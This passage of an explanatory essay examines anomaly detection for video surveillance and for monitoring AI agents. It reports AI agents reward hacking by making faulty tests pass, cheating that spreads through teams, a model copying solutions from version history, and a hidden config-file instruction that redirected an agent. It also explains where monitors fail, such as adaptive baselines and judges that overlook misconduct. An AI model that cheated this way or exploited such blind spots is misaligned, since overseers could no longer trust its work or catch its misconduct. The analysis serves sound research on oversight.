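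A learned-baseline detector correctly flags the rifle and ignores an ordinary wait for a friend. But it also wrongly flags the cyclist and the proof, and it misses the speeding and the cheating.

Harmless anomalies can be hard to tell apart from harmful ones. Suppose a company sets agents to work on an open mathematical problem, and after thousands of failed runs one succeeds by a method no earlier run had tried. Both the success and the steps that led to it are highly improbable relative to the earlier runs, but the agent has done exactly what the company wanted. If another agent passed by exploiting a bug in the proof-checking software, its run might be just as improbable, and the anomaly score alone would not distinguish the two. Ruff and colleagues point out that anomalies can be the most valuable data in a collection, such as the records of cancer patients who survive for a very long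 time.

In a public square, the harmless anomalies that a detector flags are people. *FairOD* (Shekhar and Shah, 2020) notes that outlier detection is designed to find rare, minority samples, and that the results are unjust when belonging to a minority has nothing to do with crime or fraud. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) adds that the behavior a detector learns as mainstream may just be that of the majority group.

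### When cheating becomes normal

Harms that are common challenge Denning's hypothesis more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly a forbidden act can become the norm. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents each received a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents behaved honestly if they submitted correct code or pointed out the error, and cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for instance with code written to return the wrong answer on that test. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

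Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Once agents saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of them cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

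A detector that used such a team's own runs as its baseline would treat cheating as normal and flag the rare agent that reported the faulty test. Cheating would stand out much more if the baseline came from agents working alone.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated by design, and 64 always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A monitor that refitted its baseline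 after every round would have rated the cheat less unusual each time.

The experiments do not show how common cheating is among agents in companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only one type of task. Behavior also varied by model. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the agents that cheated had the same model and the same rule against cheating as those that behaved well when working alone. They differed only in what they were told about acceptance or could see of their teammates' work.

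Vaid counted the cheats with a program that compared the code and test results with a written definition of cheating. AI readers who did not know the experimental condition then checked what the program flagged. The program's precision was 78 percent in the first experiment and, after a revision, at least 99.4 percent in the next six. The definition worked even though cheating was too common to be detected by its rarity.

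### How strong the link has to be

A filter based on rarity can be useful despite many such exceptions, as long as the cases it selects contain a larger share of harm than the cases it passes over. Let p(x) now be the density of harmless behavior, q(x) the density of harmful behavior and ε the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case at x is harmful is

εq(x) / (εq(x) + (1 − ε)p(x))

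If harmful behavior is equally likely to turn up anywhere, q(x) is the same for every x, and the probability of harm rises as p(x) falls, so ranking cases by rarity also ranks them by their probability of being harmful. Ruff and colleagues note that some well-known methods make this assumption without stating it. The assumption is false for scouting. People scouting a building do much the same things as people waiting outside it, so q(x) is high where p(x) is high.

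The formula also avoids part of the problem Le Lan and Dinh describe. Stretching a scale changes p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, so the probability of harm stays the same in every reversible description. But an operator needs q(x) to calculate that probability, and q(x) amounts to a guess about what harmful behavior looks like.

Le Lan and Dinh concluded that a sound detector should give the same result under any such re-description. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version of the paper mainly because they did not accept this principle. In a commentary, appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI, sides with the reviewers. It argues that density works well enough if anomalies overlap little with normal behavior, make up a small share of cases and do not cluster in one place. This reply is fair, but whether the conditions hold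 depends on the features, so an engineer still needs some idea of the harm to choose features for which they hold.

Good features can help a great deal. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that breaks agents' runs into single actions and has a language model summarize each one without project-specific details. The tool places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs, such as those of one AI model, is denser than the others. On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the organizers have removed, the map showed an unusual cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been copying the original code from the project's version history, which the organizers had not known was possible. After they blocked this, its score fell from 50 percent to 18.8 percent.

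Zhong and colleagues also measured how far down the tool's ranking the first confirmed misconduct appeared. Its average position in three tests was 1, 4 and 3, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. When they left out the summaries in the third test, the average position fell from 3 to 31, slightly worse than chance, even though the agents and their misconduct were the same. In practice, an operator might take longer to find misconduct, because these rankings covered only the group of runs in which it had occurred.

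Comparing groups could also help with Vaid's teams. Cheating was common among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, but it would stand out in a comparison with agents working alone. The method needs at least one group that behaves better than the rest. A person still has to judge the difference, because many distinctive patterns are legitimate strategies, as Zhong and colleagues note.

The link between harm and rarity is weakest when someone is trying to hide. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, favored anomaly detection for threats nobody has seen before, but one warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behavior. According to the report, human-written descriptions of known threats have historically worked better in cybersecurity than automated anomaly flags. Human intruders can also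 blend in. Gates and Taylor cite researchers who found a detector's blind spots and altered their attacks to fit them. Rarity is a better guide to accidents, clumsy attacks and misconduct that nobody has tried to conceal.

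## How video systems learn what is normal

A camera system that flags unusual behavior needs a baseline, and the most obvious source is the camera's own footage. San Francisco's transit agency, Muni, bought such a system in 2012. BRS Labs, a Houston company, supplied the software, AISight, under a five-year, $2 million contract. METRO Magazine reported that the system would go into 12 stations with 22 cameras each. AISight had no list of offenses to work from. According to SFBay (2012), it would spend a couple of weeks establishing what normal behavior looked like at a location, then text staff when it detected something irregular.

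As Vision Systems Design explained, AISight detected and tracked moving objects, learned their patterns of behavior and flagged departures from those patterns. Many other systems required someone to program specific objects and behaviors for each scene, which was expensive. BRS Labs (2014) later announced that Atlanta's transit authority had also chosen AISight. The San Francisco reports date from around when the contract was signed, so they describe what the company promised and cannot show how many of the text messages were worth reading.

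### Rebuilding the picture

A common research method skips the tracking and works on the picture itself. An engineer collects footage in which nothing abnormal happens and uses it to train an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes each picture into a much shorter string of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. The short string has no room for every detail, so the network becomes good at rebuilding what it has seen often, such as people walking along a path. Software then runs new footage through the network and measures how badly each rebuilt picture matches the original. If a picture has n pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt brightness, the usual error score is the average squared difference:

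e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here is an invented example with pictures of only four pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| | Original | Rebuilt | Squared differences | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.005 |
| Cyclist | 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0.25, 0.01, 0.16 | 0.105 |

The network never rebuilt a bicycle during training, so it rebuilds the cyclist badly, with an error 21 times as high as the pedestrian's. With a threshold of 0.05, the software flags the cyclist but not the pedestrian.

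In a variant of this method, the network predicts the next frame from several earlier ones. Someone who suddenly starts running is further along than predicted, even if each frame looks ordinary on its own. This version is close to the formal definition of an anomaly. If each pixel's brightness follows a bell curve of fixed width around its predicted value, the squared error equals the surprisal, −log p(x | t), apart from a scale factor and a constant. The context t is the earlier frames.

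Detectors trained only on normal footage can both flag harmless scenes and miss crimes. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) tested two such detectors in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*. An autoencoder tended to give high scores to harmless scenes that were new to it. The other detector tried to rebuild each new scene from a dictionary of small patterns from normal video. It could rebuild the crimes well too, so their error scores stayed low.

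### When normal changes

A baseline also goes out of date. Some dictionary detectors learn what is normal from the opening part of a video, and Sultani and colleagues note that these detectors raise many false alarms when the scene changes, for instance with the time of day. AISight was supposed to avoid this by building a store of knowledge about each camera's view that Biometric Update's *U.S. cities increasingly using BRS Labs’ Biometric Surveillance* called "ever-changing".

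A simple way to keep a baseline current is a running average. Suppose software computes one error score e each night and compares it with an average m of earlier nights. It raises an alert if e is more than twice m, and then updates the average:

new m = 0.9m + 0.1e

The average has long been 0.1 when a man starts sleeping on a mattress in front of the camera, which raises the nightly score to 1. The software raises an alert on each of the first six nights. By the seventh night, the average has risen to 0.52 and the threshold to 1.04, so the alerts stop.

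At Kottbusser Tor, such a system would spare the officer a useless alert every night. But the same arithmetic applies to anything that recurs, including a person who scouts a building every evening for two weeks. Berlin's tender asks for alarms about "repeated appearances", but an adaptive baseline makes an alarm less likely with each appearance. Whoever sets the weights decides how long something has to go on before it counts as normal. Slower updating, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, would keep the alerts coming for 59 nights, including the useless ones about the man on the mattress.

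### What the test videos count as abnormal

Researchers compare detectors on shared collections of video in which someone has marked the abnormal parts. The UCSD videos show a campus walkway, and Sultani and colleagues write that the anomalies include small carts, people walking across the walkway, and "non pedestrian entities (skater, biker and wheelchair)". If the labels follow that description, a detector scores lower if it doesn't flag a person in a wheelchair.

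Other early collections are similar. Abnormal events in the Avenue videos include loitering, running and throwing objects, according to SVIP Lab's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, the page for a later collection that added chasing and brawling. Two long recordings from subway stations include people who walk the wrong way or skip payment. Most of these acts harm nobody, but they were included because they differ from what people usually do in front of those cameras.

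UCF-Crime, which Sultani and colleagues published in 2018, instead targets 13 kinds of event that the team chose for their "significant impact on public safety". Seven involve violence or destruction (fights, assaults, abuse, shootings, explosions, arson and vandalism), four are kinds of theft (burglary, robbery, shoplifting and other stealing), and the other two are road accidents and arrests. The dataset contains 1,900 surveillance videos totaling 128 hours. Half are normal, and the other half show at least one of these events. The team searched for the events on YouTube and LiveLeak and discarded videos in which the anomaly was not clear.

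Sultani and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to list all possible anomalous events, and that a detector built for one kind, such as violence, is therefore of limited use. The case for leaving wrongdoing undefined starts from the same premise, but their dataset, UCF-Crime, uses a list of 13 kinds of event. The list includes arrest, which usually shows the police doing their job. Two years later, in *Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance*, Zhu, Chen and Sultani (2020) still defined anomalies broadly as events that are "unusual and signify irregular behavior". But a detector that does well on UCF-Crime has to find the listed events, whether or not they are improbable at that camera.

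"Anomaly detection" covers two tasks. Software trained on the UCSD walkway footage learns a baseline and flags departures from it, such as a wheelchair. Software trained on UCF-Crime learns to recognize listed events from examples, much as Fraunhofer's software learns to recognize kicks, although the UCF-Crime list is longer and less exact.

### Learning from labeled videos

Marking the exact start and end of every crime in 128 hours of video takes a long time, so Sultani and colleagues labeled each training video only as normal or as containing an anomaly somewhere. Their software cuts every video into 32 equal segments. An existing network turns each segment into 4,096 numbers that describe its appearance and movement, and a small new network turns those numbers into an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

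To train the small network, the software pairs a video that contains an anomaly with a normal one and looks only at the highest-scoring segment of each. The best guess is that the top segment of the abnormal video shows the event. The top segment of the normal video is the harmless moment that looks most like trouble. Training lowers a quantity called the ranking loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − top abnormal score + top normal score)

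If the top scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. If training moves them to 0.95 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.15. The full formula adds a small penalty for sudden jumps in score between neighboring segments and another for giving many segments high scores, because a crime usually takes up only a short part of a video.

This works without exact labels because training rewards the network for giving high scores to things that appear only in the abnormal videos, such as a person pointing a gun at a cashier. Shelves and customers appear in both normal shop videos and videos of robberies, so giving them high scores would raise the top scores in both groups and would not help separate the groups. The method is still in use, and *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) again divided each video into 32 pieces.

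### What an AUC measures

Most papers on video anomaly detection report one number, the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of abnormal frames the software flags against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, across all score thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half.

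For example, suppose two abnormal frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal frames score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The abnormal frame has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal frame, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or the base rate, it is convenient for comparing methods, but it can't be used to tell how many alerts would be false in a real control room.

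On UCF-Crime, the autoencoder had an AUC of 50.6, the dictionary 65.5 and the new method 75.4. Sultani and colleagues also measured false alarms on the normal test videos, using a threshold of 50 percent. The rate was 27.2 percent for the autoencoder, 3.1 percent for the dictionary and 1.9 percent for their own method. One of its false alarms came from a crowd that suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

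The autoencoder had a hard test because it had to learn a single idea of normal from hundreds of videos of different places, whereas AISight was meant to learn a separate one for each camera. The autoencoder's poor result therefore may not mean that training on normal footage alone is hopeless. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists that result beside newer scores.

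Scores have risen a lot since 2018. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026) lists published AUC scores of up to 91.58 on UCF-Crime, the highest from a 2025 model called GS-MoE. The standard AUC mostly compares frames from different videos, but an operator needs software that ranks a robbery above the quiet hours at the same camera. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared only frames from the same video, GS-MoE's score fell to 86.8, and the score of another model, DSANet, fell from 89.4 to 69.8.

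The ranking loss helps explain the gap. If grainy footage of shop counters appears mainly in the abnormal training videos, a network can lower its loss by giving all such footage a high score, without locating a robbery. Abdulaziz and Bondarev found signs of this when they split normal footage into two groups by properties unrelated to crime, such as resolution or color encoding. Every model they examined gave the two groups systematically different scores. With GS-MoE, the score alone could distinguish which of two normal videos had which color encoding about 83 percent of the time. Except for color encoding, these biases mostly cancel out in the standard AUC, but in a real deployment a camera of the wrong type might repeatedly raise false alarms.

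The audit also casts doubt on small improvements. UCF-Crime has only 290 test videos, and when Abdulaziz and Bondarev repeatedly drew new samples from them, no lead of 0.4 or 0.5 points between models built on the same features persisted. Several recent papers claim progress based on margins of that size.

### Asking a vision-language model

Since about 2024, many researchers have skipped the training and asked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) tested such models on surveillance clips of one to three seconds. One prompt told the models to answer 1 if a clip contained "any anomalous human behavior" and 0 if it did not. *MoG-VLM* (2026) has one model describe frames and another rate the descriptions from 0 to 1. The instructions mention violence, accidents, suspicious behavior and anything that deviates "from typical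 video footage". The software then examines the moments around high-scoring frames more closely.

These models make open-ended judgments about what is typical. They have usually seen no earlier footage from the camera, so they can rely only on the images and text they were trained on. That is enough to detect crimes that look much the same everywhere. On UCF-Crime, the method in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reached an AUC of 86.1 without any training on surveillance video, compared with 87.3 for a model trained on labeled videos.

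Some systems let the operator write down what to look for. *HyCoVAD* (2025) gives a language model written rules for normal and abnormal behavior and asks it which rules a scene breaks. With *ESOM* (2026), a user describes an anomaly in ordinary words and the software converts the description into categories. The target would again be a written text, which residents could contest and an operator could change without retraining anything.

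However, the software may not follow the user's written definition. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, showed this with a video that contains both a shooting and an explosion. If a user changes the definition from "shooting" to "explosion", the high scores should move from one event to the other. But the LaGoVAD system produced nearly identical scores under both definitions, and both events scored high. Song and Lee call this "definition blindness".

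The usual test conceals the problem. It compares frames of the event that the user asked for with all other frames, and nearly all of those are normal. On UCF-Crime, LaGoVAD had an AUC of 80.8 when the comparison frames were normal. When they showed other anomalies it had 49.9, which is no better than guessing. But normal frames made up 96.4 percent of the comparison, so the combined score was

0.964 × 80.8 + 0.036 × 49.9 ≈ 79.7

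and looked respectable. Song and Lee also tested a part of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition at all. On two other collections, its score was only about one point below that of the full system.

The proposed remedy scores each definition relative to the others. A violent event may raise the match with "shooting", "explosion" and "fighting" all at once. Subtracting the average match removes this shared part and leaves what is specific to each definition. With normal frames left out, the method had AUCs of 76 to 87 on three collections, compared with 41 to 49 for LaGoVAD and 55 to 71 for general vision-language models. The general models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may well follow definitions better. All the definitions described events from existing collections, and nearly all of these events were easier to picture than lingering "without cause". An operator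 who typed in that phrase might get a general detector of trouble, and the problem would not show up in the usual AUC.

### One idea of normal for every street

Systems trained on UCF-Crime or built on a vision-language model apply much the same idea of normal to every camera. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, argue that this defeats the purpose of anomaly detection. In their main example, a boxing match, a fight is normal in the ring but not in the audience, yet a model that has learned to recognize fighting will tend to flag both. In their view, the field has shifted toward action recognition, the task of naming what people in a video are doing.

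A better prompt could perhaps teach a vision-language model about boxing rings, but it is harder to handle cases where only location separates normal behavior from abnormal. People may regularly walk on the grass in one part of a scene and never in another, and cars may park along one stretch of a street but not the next. Only earlier footage shows where each behavior is normal, so knowing what grass is doesn't help. Ramachandra, Vatsavai and Jones (2020) had already argued that a person monitoring a bank of screens faces a separate detection problem for each scene.

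Mumcu and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from major conferences in 2024 and 2025. None modeled what is normal at each location in a scene, and sixteen relied on what a language model had already learned about what is normal. Only five tested whether the software could identify the unusual part of the picture, which a reviewer needs to know. The standard AUC score doesn't measure this, so software that flags a frame because of a swaying tree gets full credit if someone is robbing a pedestrian elsewhere in the frame.

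Mumcu and colleagues ran their experiment on Street Scene, a collection of video from one camera above a street. In their paper *Street Scene*, Ramachandra and Jones (2019) marked 205 anomalous events of 17 types in the footage, including jaywalking and illegal parking. The table shows AUCs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Where its idea of normal comes from | UCF-Crime | Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
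| VADTree | Pretrained models | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | Pretrained models | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | Pretrained models | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Labeled videos and a pretrained model | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal footage of the street | not tested | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal footage of the street | not tested | 0.67 |

The general methods did little better than guessing on street footage, even though they had done well on UCF-Crime. VERA scored zero because it called every frame normal, so all frames tied. Counting ties as half would raise its score to 0.5, which is still a failure, especially since the training had included the anomalous videos from the test.

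The two methods that learned from the street itself did better, but they scored only 0.67, which means they rated a normal frame as more unusual than an abnormal one in about a third of the pairs. Mumcu and colleagues have a stake in the comparison, because they developed MLLM-EVAD and Jones helped create Street Scene. They present the numbers to illustrate a structural weakness rather than to rank the methods.

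The experiment supports Mumcu and colleagues' claim that a general model does not detect what is unusual for a particular street. It does not show that such a model misses harm, since jaywalking and illegal parking are mostly minor offenses. Software that does not flag jaywalkers may still suit a police force that wants alerts about assaults. Mumcu and colleagues accept that general models are useful when the goal is only to find common events such as fights and falls. General models also work on a new camera from the first day, while a scene-specific model must first be trained on normal footage from that camera. For this reason, they want models that an operator can update with new footage without starting over.

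MLLM-EVAD suggests that operators can combine the two approaches, using a vision-language model to describe activity in words and footage of the street to supply the baseline. But a single street is a narrow test. Northwestern Polytechnical University's NWPU Campus dataset covers 43 scenes and includes events that are normal in one scene and abnormal in another. A model that gives such an event the same score everywhere will be wrong about it in one of the two scenes.

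## How monitors learn what is normal for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the closest thing to a scene is the combination of a model, a task and a set of tools. As with cameras, the builder of a monitor must therefore decide how narrow to make the baseline and what to record.

### What a monitor can measure

An agent's log already consists of separate, named events, so software doesn't have to find the agent the way it has to find a person in a video. The simplest thing to score is the order of tool calls. For example, an agent that has always run a test before changing a file may one day change the file first. A monitor can also score the arguments of each call, which are details the agent fills in, such as a file name or an address. Two runs can make the same calls in the same order, and only the address may show that one of them sent invoices to a stranger. A monitor can also track totals,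 such as the data an agent sends or the computing time it uses.

Judging whether a plan fits its task also requires the text of the task. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also record its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output, but a company that rents access to a model over the internet usually can't. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes this limitation for MindGuard, which detects manipulated tools with an average precision of 94 to 99 percent. MindGuard needs the model's attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text.

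### Does the plan fit the task?

Advani's detector, Trajectory Guard, scores how well an agent's plan fits its task and how the steps are ordered. It learned from 5,752 good runs. Some came from customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and telecommunications, and others were harmless sequences of tool calls.

The network has two halves. One turns the task description into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, squeezes them into another 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from those, much as an autoencoder rebuilds a picture. Training lowers the sum

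loss = mismatch + 0.5 × rebuilding error

where, with d as the distance between two sets of 128 numbers,

mismatch = max(0, d(task, its own run) − d(task, another task's run) + 1)

Training teaches the monitor to match each task with its own run and not with the runs of other tasks. This requires no examples of misconduct, because a good run for one task serves as an example of a wrong plan for another.

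In one of Advani's examples, an agent looks up new music releases and then a chart of rock songs. In the spoiled version, it also closes the music app between the two lookups and opens a podcast app at the end. The table shows a simplified score for each run, calculated as the distance from the task plus half the average rebuilding error. The numbers are invented, and each position has two coordinates instead of 128. The task is at (1.0, 0.2).

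| Run | Position | Distance from task | Rebuilding error of each step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.115 |
| Spoiled | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.04, 0.24 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 |

The software flags the spoiled run at a threshold of 0.3. The alert is correct, but the only consequence was that someone who wanted rock songs also got a podcast app.

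The language model GPT-5 wrote both the anomalies in the main test and those Advani used to choose the threshold. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and therefore also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It caught 86 percent of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

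The F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. A long run does not fit well into 128 numbers, so the network rebuilds it badly even when nothing is wrong. This seriously limits the method for coding agents, whose runs can be far longer.

General-purpose models that Advani asked to judge the same runs did about as well. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard. The small network is faster, taking 32 milliseconds per run while the general-purpose models took between 557 and 892, so it could more easily check a plan before the agent carries it out.

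### Rules drawn from earlier runs

A learned baseline can also be a set of rules that a person can read. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives such rules from the traffic between an agent and its tools, without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent looks up symptom keywords (A1), analyzes the description (A2), and then contacts orthopedics (B) and psychiatry (M) in either order. From many normal runs, the software learns that A1 precedes A2, A2 precedes every department, and the order of the departments doesn't matter. It then splits the run into two units, A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M.

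A language model summarizes similar units as rules. If one run sent a patient with knee pain to orthopedics and another sent a patient with arm pain there, the rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. The software then checks whether each new run follows a familiar order and obeys the rules. A run that contacts orthopedics before looking up any symptoms has the wrong order. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has a familiar order but breaks the rule about symptoms. The software treats a run as abnormal if it fails either check.

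A clinic could read and correct these rules, which it could not do with 128 numbers. Applying the rules still takes judgment, because the rule about knees and arms doesn't mention ankle pain and a language model has to decide whether it is close enough.

The team tested the method on this agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs came from improper requests or malicious tool responses, and in these the agent made its calls in an unfamiliar order. The other half came from small changes to normal requests or responses, and the order of calls was familiar. The anomalies therefore include both attacks and implausible results that nobody intended.

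The baselines were language models that judged the runs without the rules. With the rules, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score rose from 0.85 to 0.97 in the clinic, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.65 to 0.94 in purchasing. Most of the gain came from finding more abnormal runs, but precision sometimes fell. For the smaller Gemma 3 model in purchasing, the share of abnormal runs found rose from 35 to 71 percent, while precision fell from 98 to 77 percent.

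In a trial at a technology company, an internal team planted 140 disturbed sequences in the runs of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the software caught 132 of them. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, though each step looked ordinary on its own. The figure covers only planted anomalies, so it does not measure how many ordinary runs the rules would flag.

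### Loops and detours

The anomalies in *TrajAD* are mostly mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started from successful runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They spoiled one step in each run and had a language model write the rest as if the agent had carried on regardless. This gave them 31,742 spoiled runs, which they paired with the originals. The spoiled runs are of three types, in roughly equal numbers:

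- task failure, in which the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool
- inefficiency, in which the agent reaches the goal with unnecessary steps or loops
- unwarranted continuation, in which the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished

A run is inefficient under the formal definition if any shorter run would have reached the same result. Most human work would also be anomalous if this definition were applied literally.

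The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to label each run and identify the first wrong step. It reached an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without this training and 0.68 for a model twice its size. It correctly located and described the error in 54 percent of cases, while the models without this training each did so in less than 10 percent. The largest of these had 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether a leading model would need the training.

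The detector also worked on a kind of task it had not been trained on. When the team left the simulated physical tasks out of the training, its F1 score on them was 0.83, compared with 0.84 when they were included. Its accuracy at locating the error fell more, from 53 to 38 percent.

TrajAD learned from examples to detect listed kinds of anomalies, as the detectors trained on UCF-Crime did. These anomalies need not be improbable, since agents may quite commonly repeat a command that has just failed. When TrajAD detects an error, the agent is meant to return to the state before the error and try again, without a security team being involved.

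The list is of limited use for catching wrongdoing. An agent that efficiently followed a user's instruction to copy the customer database to a stranger's server would show none of the three types. It might also score well on Trajectory Guard's measure of fit, because its plan would match the task exactly.

### Baselines in company use

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for its cloud customers, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. The operator collects data for two to four weeks, including how many rounds of reasoning the agent goes through, how often it uses each tool, how often it hands a task to a person and how often it finishes. Software then learns a normal range for each measure and raises an alert when a value falls outside it. If the invoice agent usually hands 4 to 6 percent of its tasks to a person,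 a daily rate of 15 percent would trigger an alert.

Such rates show that an agent has changed, but they often miss a single bad run. If one run in a thousand opens a password file, the averages barely change.

AWS recommends investigating unusual performance (such as slow responses) automatically, sending unusual behavior to a person, and immediately escalating anything relevant to security. Without this sorting, it warns, teams will receive too many alerts and start to ignore them. Someone still has to decide in advance which anomalies are relevant to security.

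According to AWS, a monitor whose baseline is never updated will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS suggests a weekly rolling window for agents that developers are still changing and a monthly or longer one for stable agents. It also wants the baseline to catch slow drift, which conflicts with updating it regularly. Suppose an agent opens password files in 1 percent of its runs and that share grows by a tenth every week. A comparison with the previous week would only ever show a 10 percent rise, but after half a year the share would have reached 12 percent. An operator who also kept the first month's record for comparison would notice the change.

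In Google Cloud's layered service, the reasoning model examines only sessions that the statistical models have already flagged. If a harmful act is common enough to look ordinary, it may never reach the reasoning model, which could have identified it as harmful. So Google's design relies on harm being unusual, even though a reasoning model gives the verdict.

The service's named threats include failures such as endless loops and repeated retries, as well as "rogue agents" that abandon their assigned role. The service works only for agents built with Google's development kit and running on Google's platform. Their owners must turn it on and let it read the agents' prompts and responses.

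Training a detector on execution logs does not guarantee that it will work well. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged two-thirds of the harmless data.

### Asking a model to read the whole run

An open-ended judge needs no earlier runs from the agent. OpenAI has used one on its internal coding agents for tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Small differences in the prompt can matter.

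*PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts the judge to score the run from 0 to 100 and suggests treating the score as the probability that the run "contains something unethical". A score of 50 means the judge has no idea. *Back to Basics* (2026) prompts the monitor to judge whether the agent is doing anything the user would find concerning, but tells it that merely accessing available information is "never suspicious", even if the information is sensitive or seems irrelevant.

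Under that exception, it isn't suspicious for the invoice agent to open the password file, and the judge should react only if the agent then uses the passwords for something else. With the *PreAct-Bench* prompt, the judge might or might not flag the same step. The exception is reasonable because agents look through many files they turn out not to need, but it also lets an agent scout a system freely as long as it only looks.

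The *Back to Basics* prompt is part of a two-stage design. One model must pick at least ten quotations from the run as evidence for or against suspicion, and another model then evaluates them. The quotations could also help a human reviewer, who can check them more easily than the whole run.

Judges can miss misconduct that resembles normal work. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from a coding test in which an agent looked up the official solution in the project's version history. The model called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Looking through a project's history is usually routine, so a statistical baseline would fail in much the same way.

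Telling a judge what to look for can make it less accurate. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told judges to look for it. The AUC of the older GPT-4o mini rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.97 to 0.93. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest runs, the share of cheats GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86 percent to 58 percent. The team suggests that the examples may have made the model focus on particular tricks. This was one case study on one benchmark, but it is some evidence for not specifying what to look for when the judge is good enough.

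### The same output for a different reason

A camera cannot record the different mechanism in Hawkins's definition of an outlier, but an AI model's developer can record everything that happens inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use these records to flag an output that the model produced for a different reason than in trusted cases, even if the output looks ordinary.

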